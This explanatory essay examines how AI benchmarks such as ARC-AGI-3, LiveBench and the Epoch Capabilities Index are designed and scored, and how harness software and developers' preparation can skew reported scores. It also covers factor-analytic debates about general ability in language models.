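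The small systems did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8%, Vakde's network 7% and CompressARC 4%. The harder rules therefore removed some of the easy ways to score well, but not all of them. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026.

### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The screen changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The prompt for AI models contains little more than a statement that they are playing a game and instructions to try to win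 and reply with an action.

A player therefore has to try actions to find out what they do, guess which situation counts as winning, and plan a route to it, none of which the older puzzles required. Each game has several levels. The first is deliberately easy and takes the place of instructions, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make its games unfamiliar. A well-known game such as Pokémon would be a poor test of learning, because the web is full of guides to it. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They are also supposed to differ from one another, and the designers test this by comparing the lengths of programs that win them. If two games each took 200 lines of code to win, but a single 200-line program could win both, they would probably be too similar.

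To make sure that luck was not enough to win, the foundation also had software play the games at random for up to a million steps. The designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for first levels. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

The most important change in ARC-AGI-3 is that its private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so even a million variations on the public games would be poor practice for them. In ARC-AGI-2, the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones, and there were about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, compared with 55 semi-private and 55 fully private ones.

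The foundation leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. It released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, to show how little those scores would mean. It also tries to exclude systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3, but that rule is hard to enforce because outsiders can't see what a company trained its model on. A developer could hire game designers to invent thousands of unusual games, and some would share mechanics with the private ones. The new design makes preparation more expensive but still possible.

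### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 also counts how many actions a player needs. A program that tries everything may eventually win, but it will need far more actions than someone who has understood the game. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

For each level, the score compares a human baseline, h, with the number of actions the AI took, a:

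level score = [min(1.15, h ÷ a)]²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first try. If the number of people is even, the foundation uses the slower of the two in the middle. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but the formula as printed would allow 1.15², or about 132%.)

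Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the player completed. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions. An agent completes the first four levels in 20, 25, 40 and 40 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weight × score |
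|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | (20/20)² = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | (20/25)² = 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | (20/40)² = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | (20/40)² = 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **4.03** |

The agent scores 4.03 ÷ 15, or about 27%. The cap doesn't affect this score, because completing four levels allows up to 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. Without the squaring, the same agent would score about 41%. If the test counted only whether each level was completed, with the same weights, the agent would score 67%. Because the same play can produce such different scores, a percentage on ARC-AGI-3 can't be read as the share of games or levels that a model has solved.

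When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. The scoring formula is strict, but scores this low still mean the models achieved almost nothing beyond an occasional easy level. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game would score 6.7% if it was as efficient as the human baseline, and about 0.27% if it needed five times as many actions, which is where the foundation stops a run.

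A low score didn't necessarily mean that the games were too hard for these models. In a 2025 preview contest on a few early games, a simple learning program had scored 12.58% by predicting which actions would change the screen and exploring those. The way the test presented the games may have hampered the leading models, and their successors have since come close to full marks in some test setups.

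A typical member of the public would probably score well below 100%, although the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. That figure again means that at least two of about ten people completed each game. The median leaves out anyone who gave up on a level, so it describes fairly successful players. Someone who finished every level but needed 50% more actions than the baseline would score only 44%.

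ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had wrongly expected the action count to keep separating people from machines even after machines learned to win. Brute-force programs waste actions, but a leading model that has figured out how a game works usually needs no more actions than a person.

### Refreshing the questions

Another defence is to replace questions before many models have trained on them. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training data was collected. LiveBench, a benchmark launched in 2024, takes questions from recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and updates them regularly. Each question has a definite answer that software can check.

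The protection is temporary, because developers can include this year's questions in the next model's training data. It also covers only the exact questions. Next year's mathematics competition will contain new problems, but they will resemble the old ones, and a developer can train a model on thousands of past problems and artificial variations. LiveBench shares this weakness with ARC-AGI-2.

In their saturation study, Akhtar and colleagues found that LiveBench still contained difficult questions but distinguished poorly between the leading models.

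Refreshing also makes it harder to measure progress. If new questions are 5 points harder and models have become 5 points better, scores will stay the same. The makers can check this by running older models on the new questions, as the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet did, but companies eventually withdraw older commercial models. Suitable new questions can also be scarce. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, produces about 30 problems a year. For a model that solves 90% of them, the standard error is about 5.5 points, which is too large to tell the best models apart.

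### Unsolved problems as tests

Unsolved problems are the best protection against leaked answers, since there is no answer to leak. For example, a researcher can give a model an open mathematical conjecture and have experts or proof-checking software examine the result.

Models have now passed some very hard tests of this kind. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This long-standing problem asks whether every network of points and lines that can't be split in two by removing a single line has a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. Faisal also mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

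Open problems are much less useful for comparing models. Nobody knows in advance how hard they are, and some may be impossible to settle. If two models fail to prove a conjecture, both get the same score, even though one may have come close while the other made no progress. Each problem also works only once, because later models can read the published solution.

Selective reporting is another difficulty. Suppose a company lets a model work on 1,000 open problems and announces the ten that it solves. The ten solutions are real, but readers may think the model usually succeeds when it failed 99% of the time. A fair test would require publishing the list of problems in advance and limiting time, computing and human help. When a mathematician and a model work together, as on the Riemann hypothesis, it can also be hard to say how much the model contributed.

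A model that solves an open problem may still fail at a simple, unfamiliar one. The GPT-5.6 model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture did poorly at ARC-AGI-3's games. OpenAI mostly blamed the test software, which did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning. But even if that explains the whole gap, proving a theorem and playing an unfamiliar video game require different abilities, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

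### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, the foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The new benchmark is supposed to measure what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September 2026, ARC Prize had already said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. It described ARC-AGI-3 as too tightly bounded to represent the real world, because its games have fixed rules and goals.

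A test of invention would be hard to prepare for, because a developer can't easily generate practice answers to problems that require new ideas. The need for new ideas also makes such a test hard to score. Software can check whether a grid is correct or a game is won, but a person has to judge whether an idea is new and useful, unless the designers find tasks in which a new idea leads to a result that software can measure.

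The foundation may also have to change its human baseline. The first three versions of ARC-AGI use tasks that ordinary people can do within minutes and without training. Most people are unlikely to invent anything important in a 90-minute test session, so ARC-AGI-4 will need either tasks that call for small inventions many people can manage or a comparison with experts.

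## How the software around a model changes its score

A language model only reads and writes text, so other software, called a harness, has to present the test questions, keep a record and act on the model's replies. The harness does very little in a multiple-choice test, but in a test that lasts hundreds of turns, such as ARC-AGI-3, it can affect the score as much as the choice of model does.

### What happens in one turn

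In ARC-AGI-3, the harness writes the current grid as text, adds the instructions and a record of earlier turns, and sends it all to the model. The model reasons and replies. The harness finds an action in the reply, passes it to the game, and selects what to keep for the next turn.

The last step matters because a model's only record of earlier requests is what the harness sends again. Suppose that on turn 10 a model infers that the third key rotates a shape, and that the shape has to match a symbol in the corner. It replies "press key 3". If the harness keeps only the reply, the input on turn 11 includes the key press and its result, but the model has to work out again why it pressed the key.

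A harness can also give the model tools, ask it to check its answer and retry, or stop the test when spending reaches a limit, so a score depends on the model, the harness and the budget together. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had exceeded the foundation's $10,000 testing limit for the 55 semi-private games, and announced a hard cap on spending per game. The old limit works out at about $180 a game. A few months later, the best run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's own harness cost about $475 a game, so a strict cap at the old level would probably have lowered its score.

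### Buying points on ARC-AGI-2

Budget was already affecting scores on the older grid puzzles in late 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. With a harness from the startup Poetiq, it solved 54% at $31 per puzzle. Such harnesses have the model propose a solution, check it against the example grids, and use the errors to revise it. Poetiq reported similar gains for Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.

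The harness multiplied the cost by 38, and each additional solved puzzle cost about $131. If every attempt had an independent 31% chance of success and the harness always recognised a correct answer, two attempts would have been enough to reach 52%, and 38 would have solved nearly every puzzle. So the model mostly kept failing on the same puzzles, and more money could not fix that without a better model. The Decoder reports that Poetiq later reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for under $8 per puzzle.

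Developers also sell extra reasoning as part of the model. On one puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), while Google's Deep Think version used 138,000. If an outside company had written software to produce those 138,000 tokens, the foundation would have listed the result in a separate category for harnesses.

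### Why ARC Prize refused harnesses at first

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the foundation ruled that official scores would not use a harness. Some software still had to show the model the grids, so the foundation used a minimal harness that gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation compared this to a person walking into a testing centre without having heard of the games. It argued that a harness full of advice about the games would measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the advice.

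*ARC-AGI-3* supports the rule with an experiment. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on all the public games. In a variant of one game, TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that models could read the grids well enough, and that success on games a designer had seen would not carry over to others.

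The first conclusion follows, at least for TR87. The second is less certain because, according to the paper, the three games the researchers worked from did not include TR87 or BP35. If so, the harness helped enormously with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another, which is partial transfer. The experiment also doesn't show whether the minimal harness was limiting the models' performance.

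The rule had a large exception. Models could use any tools their developers had built behind the API (the interface through which customers send requests), where the foundation can't see them. The foundation even expected good harness ideas to end up there. Prompting models to reason step by step began as outside software around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. The rule could therefore exclude a technique added by an outsider, then allow it a year later as part of a product. This makes sense for testing what companies offer to everyone, but it doesn't measure the model alone.

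For everything else, the foundation opened a community leaderboard with self-reported scores on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports that in May the foundation listed its own adaptation of OpenClaw at 5.2% for $2,912. OpenClaw is an agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, so these features evidently didn't guarantee a good score.

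Official scores stayed close to zero that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%. Around that time, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to invite models to write notes for their next turn, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

### OpenAI's two settings

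In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the easier public ones. OpenAI found the scores odd because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so it looked at what the official harness was doing.

OpenAI identified two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only the moves and the brief notes in the model's replies. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so that limit allows about 42 grids even at one character per cell, and a game can take hundreds of moves. The model therefore lost its plans after each action and, later in the game, the record of its early experiments.

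OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on each move. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48%.

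Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% five days earlier, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with Sol's 38.3%, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games and Sol's from the public ones. With the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would score roughly 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. This estimate is crude, but it makes the claimed victory doubtful.

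In response, François Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he now accepted general settings that a developer offers to all its API customers, even if they differed between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." As The Decoder points out, he was in effect conceding that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

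### Two official scores for one model

By September ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the standard harness as carrying forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had asked. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at several settings for how much the model reasons.

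| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column. At the same "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. More reasoning also made the test cheaper to run, because the model took fewer actions and so made fewer requests. On 96% of levels, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester.

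Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". This is a little puzzling if retained reasoning explains the gain, since there should have been hardly any to retain. Keeping a usable history of the game may have mattered more.

Constantin is right that people should not have compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since Sol was tested on the standard harness. But the headline understates the model's contribution. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, up from Sol's 7.8% about two months earlier. Even with its reasoning retained, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. The adapter worked so well for Astra because Astra was already much better at the games.

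TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal gives the scores that the foundation announced in December for Astra and two other models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
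| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

For Fable 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had given 79% in November. The model comes first on the standard harness either way.

The standard harness separates GPT-6.2 Astra from Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points, and the adapter, whose scores are now saturated, separates them by 2.5. Some of the 20 points may come from how much each model relies on reasoning that the standard harness discards, so the larger gap doesn't by itself show that the standard harness is the better measure. A model that writes thorough notes will score higher on it than one that keeps its thinking in private reasoning, even if they understand the games equally well.

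### Borrowed ideas and missing memory

The foundation has reason to worry about human help. Its contest for ARC-AGI-3 allows purpose-built harnesses, and the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. An entry that Frieder describes scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry's agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which they can reread once the conversation grows too long.

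Those scores are slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard harness. The comparison is rough because the games were different, but few people would conclude that an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card is more intelligent than GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the difference comes from what people put into the software, such as the decision to keep a list of rejected guesses.

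OpenAI's complaint also has merit, and the foundation's own comparison with a visitor to the testing centre supports it. That visitor arrives without preparation but can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Wiping people's memory of their reasoning after every move, and letting them keep only a short note, would be a strange way to measure how well they learn. An intelligent player might learn to write better notes, but OpenAI's models have had little need to learn this because they are trained with their earlier reasoning available.

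These objections apply to different harnesses. As the foundation describes it, the provider adapter contains no advice about games, so it seems unlikely to supply human problem-solving. But outsiders can't read the reasoning it preserves, and each company's version may work differently. A harness that includes instructions for exploring a grid does supply human problem-solving, even if it also improves the model's memory.

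### Trying a harness on unfamiliar tasks

Many harnesses fall between these cases, and their makers will usually describe them as general. One way to check is to test whether a harness helps on tasks its makers never saw. The makers would have to stop changing it before those tasks came out, and testers would run several models with and without it. The budget should be the same both times, because on ARC-AGI-2 the harness also supplied a bigger budget. If the benefit disappears on new tasks, the harness probably contained knowledge of the old ones.

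OpenAI's settings do fairly well by this standard, since the company had built them for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. OpenAI also says its models scored badly on an earlier public benchmark because a generic harness dropped their reasoning, but it doesn't name the benchmark or give figures.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for a more ambitious harness, in which the model writes its theory of a game as a program that predicts the next grid. The harness replays all the past moves through the program and reports every wrong prediction. Once there are none, the model uses the program to search for a winning sequence of moves. The harness then plays those moves one at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

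Schema suits ARC-AGI-3's scoring well because the model can try out moves inside a program, and only moves in the real game count. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's own programming harness and 99.2% in Schema, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% and 86.1%. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% in Schema. Its score fell to 58.8% when a theory in ordinary prose replaced the program, and to 52.4% when plans continued after a failed prediction.

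Since anyone can play the public games, these results alone can't show that Schema is general. But Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. For example, a player might have to work out what a string of symbols must contain to be accepted. The table shows how many of the 21 public games GPT-6 Astra won.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
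|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* a month before DiG-bench came out in August 2026, so they can't have designed the original version around that benchmark. Extra spending doesn't explain the gain either, since Schema cost about $3.40 per completed level across the three settings, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness. Luck could easily explain the two-game difference at maximum effort, but probably not the eight-game difference at medium effort.

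The evidence is limited because the team chose which benchmarks to report and may have adjusted Schema between July and the later paper. DiG-bench is still a collection of games with hidden rules, so success there doesn't show that Schema would help with, say, a month of accounting. A test by an independent group on that kind of work would be more convincing.

The score announced in July also included retries. The team ran every game with one model, reran those that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher result. A player with an even chance of winning each game would raise its expected win rate from 50% to 75% by replaying each loss once, with no gain in ability. Rerunning games probably made little difference here, since the later paper reports 99.2% for Fable 5 alone, about the same as the 98.98% announced in July.

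Even if a method works on new tasks, that doesn't show whether the model or the people who designed the software around it deserve the credit. Writing down a theory and testing it against every past observation is a human idea, and it carries over to new tasks because it is a good one. The ARC Prize Foundation could still insist that a general intelligence should think of it unprompted. GPT-6 Astra seems to have partly done so, as the foundation observed that it wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

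Preparation for a test can also be hidden in the model itself, where changing the harness won't remove it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. One or two games are too few to decide between these explanations.

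## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of general ability

Gaming should matter less when many tests agree, because a developer who has prepared a model for one test has not necessarily prepared it for forty others. Kearns (2025) gives a statistical version of this argument in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Any one mathematics benchmark may have leaked questions or wrong answers, but the separate faults of many such benchmarks should partly cancel out when researchers combine the scores.

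How well averaging works depends on whether the benchmarks' errors are independent. Suppose each of 25 benchmarks measures ability with a typical error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 1 point (5 ÷ √25), and a developer who inflates one score by 20 points raises the average by 0.8. But if a fifth of the error variance is common to all 25 benchmarks, the typical error of the average is about 2.4 points, and adding more benchmarks with the same shared error can't bring it below 2.2.

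### Spearman's factor and Thomson's dice

Psychologists have argued about what different tests have in common since 1904, when Charles Spearman compared English schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination. Every pair of results correlated positively, with correlations ranging from 0.40 for music and pitch discrimination to 0.83 for classics and French. Later studies found the same pattern, now called the positive manifold, in many other sets of mental tests.

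Spearman's explanation was that a single general factor, g, contributes to performance on every test, alongside an ability specific to that test. A test's correlation with g is called its loading. If two tests share only g, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. Researchers average the squared loadings across all the tests to get the variance explained, the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for.

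In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can appear without a general factor. He used dice to make up scores for imaginary tests that drew on overlapping sets of small, independent abilities. Suppose people have 10,000 such abilities, and one test draws on a random 8,100 of them and another on a random 6,400. The tests will share about 5,184 abilities, and if all the abilities count equally, the correlation between the two sets of scores will be 5,184 ÷ √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72, the same as before.

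The two match because, under Thomson's account, a test that uses a share p of the small abilities behaves exactly like a test with a loading of √p.

| Test | Loading on one general factor (Spearman) | Share of small abilities used (Thomson) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.9 | 81% |
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 64% |
| Memory for digits | 0.5 | 25% |

The accounts in both columns predict correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 between the three tests, so we can't tell from the correlations which is right. Van der Maas and colleagues used a model that offers a third explanation, in which abilities strengthen one another as they develop. Fourati takes the positive manifold to imply this kind of mutual reinforcement, but Thomson's account also predicts a positive manifold, and the abilities in it don't affect one another. Dhar and colleagues trace today's arguments about general intelligence to the dispute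 between Spearman and Thomson, which has since resurfaced in neuroscience, cognitive science and education.

### Factor studies of language models

Researchers apply the method to machines by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three co-authors analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one. In the same year David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and 88 from the GLUE leaderboard, and reported a single factor that explained 85% of the variance.

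Ilić and Gilles Gignac followed this in 2024 with a study of 591 models on 12 tests. They found positive correlations among all the tests, a general factor, and a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied a related method, principal component analysis, to standard benchmark scores from a large collection of public models. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

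So language models have a positive manifold too, and a stronger one than people do, since the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in human test batteries. This does not mean that models are more generally intelligent than people, because the share of variance explained depends heavily on who is in the sample. A collection of models that runs from small ones that mostly guess to large ones that answer nearly everything will produce high correlations on almost any set of tests, just as a sample of people aged 3 to 30 would. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of models suggests, because many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard were modified copies of a few base models, and near-copies tend to have the same strengths.

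### Separating ability from size

Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all correlate, because all three increase with age. A researcher who ignored age could extract a general factor from them that reflected little more than age. Kearns argues that something similar happens with language models, whose scores depend strongly on their number of parameters.

A simple calculation shows how much size could matter. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.85 and each correlates at 0.90 with model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the benchmarks would be

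(0.85 − 0.90 × 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90²) = 0.04 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.21

Nearly all of the apparent agreement between the two benchmarks would have come from comparing large models with small ones.

Kearns compares three ways of modelling benchmark scores. Latent factor models, which psychologists use, assume that hidden abilities produce the scores and that each score also contains some error. They don't account for model size, so the strongest ability they find tends to be a proxy for size. Observational scaling laws, the approach of Ruan and colleagues, use principal components to predict how models will do on other tasks. Principal components capture as much variation as possible, including errors specific to individual tests, so they overfit the observed benchmarks. Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, allows size to influence abilities and abilities to influence scores, with some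 error in each score.

Kearns fitted all three to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language problems. The structured model fitted better than the latent factor models on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked model size disappeared. The structured model also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

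Not all the earlier studies found such a close connection with size. In Ilić's analysis of 1,232 models, the general factor correlated with size at 0.49, which would leave about three quarters of its variation unexplained by size. The real connection may be stronger, because Ilić and Gignac later found that extra size brings diminishing returns, and a plain correlation can understate a curved relationship.

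Larger models may do better on most tests because they are more able, and Kearns's model allows for this. Subtracting the effect of size could therefore also remove real differences in ability. Kearns's result undermines the narrower inference that a dominant factor in benchmark scores must be a single mental ability. It is unclear how far the result applies to the leading commercial models, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts and longer reasoning can now raise many scores without adding parameters.

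### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known combined measure of current models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes and updates. It can compare models released years apart, even though they have rarely been run on the same tests. A plain average of scores would favor models that were run on easier benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique called item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

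expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the approach, assumes that scores rise roughly linearly with capability but level off near 0% when a benchmark is too hard for a model and near 100% when it is too easy. The formula gives a smooth S-shaped curve that matches this assumption.

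For example, Epoch AI puts the difficulty of ARC-AGI at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the exponent is −0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = −0.966, and the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.381), or 72%. The WeirdML benchmark has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it. The last two rows of this table extend the calculation to the highest scores of autumn 2026.

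| ECI of the model | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

ARC-AGI separates models well within a narrow range, because expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML the same rise takes about 35 points, so the benchmark separates models of similar ability less sharply but stays useful for longer.

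The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a program estimates them together from the available scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models whose scores link their benchmarks. The program searches for the values that make all the scores most plausible, and produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability, if the statistical model is right. The method makes no assumptions about a model's developer, release date or computing power.

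The scores determine only the relative distances between models, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, after an adjustment that makes benchmarks comparable. This rule becomes harder to meet as benchmarks saturate. GPT-6 Astra scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest tier of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1, so none of those results would count towards its four. Combining benchmarks lets an index remain useful after any one of them saturates, but only if people keep writing harder ones.

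### What a point means

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

A score of 174 is meaningful only relative to other scores on the index. The ECI scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart, so Fable 5.2's 5-point lead is a quarter of the distance between those two models. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability, but IQ is scaled to the spread of scores among people, with 15 points equal to one standard deviation of the population.

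How much a 5-point lead on the index raises a model's expected score depends on the benchmark's slope. If one model is expected to score 50%, a model 5 points ahead should score about 74% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 60% on one as shallow as WeirdML. On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts scores only half a percentage point apart for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, because the benchmark is too easy for both. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain also corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time.

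In theory, a gain from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110, but this assumes that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve. If the true curves for hard benchmarks had a different shape, someone could stretch the top of the scale and fit the data about as well, and the two gains would no longer be equal. The models would stay in the same order, but a claim that progress has sped up might no longer hold.

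The values also change when Epoch AI adds results and recalculates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier reported scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One model's score changed by 3 points although the model itself did not, which is a reason for caution about small gaps between models.

Lee also shows that a single index can hide differences between a model's abilities. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general ECI, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 would be expected to. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Because Astra had the higher general index, a company that relied on that index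 to choose a programming assistant would have picked the weaker programmer of the two.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Even a high and precise ECI score doesn't explain why a model does well on so many tests. Possible common causes include the model's size and its training data. For example, adding a large collection of textbooks and worked solutions to the training data may raise scores in physics, law and medicine at once. But the model may have learned each subject separately, without getting better at subjects the textbooks leave out.

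Test formats can have the same effect. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or require answers in a fixed form, so a model that learns to follow such instructions reliably will gain points on all of them. This skill is a fairly trivial example of Thomson's small abilities.

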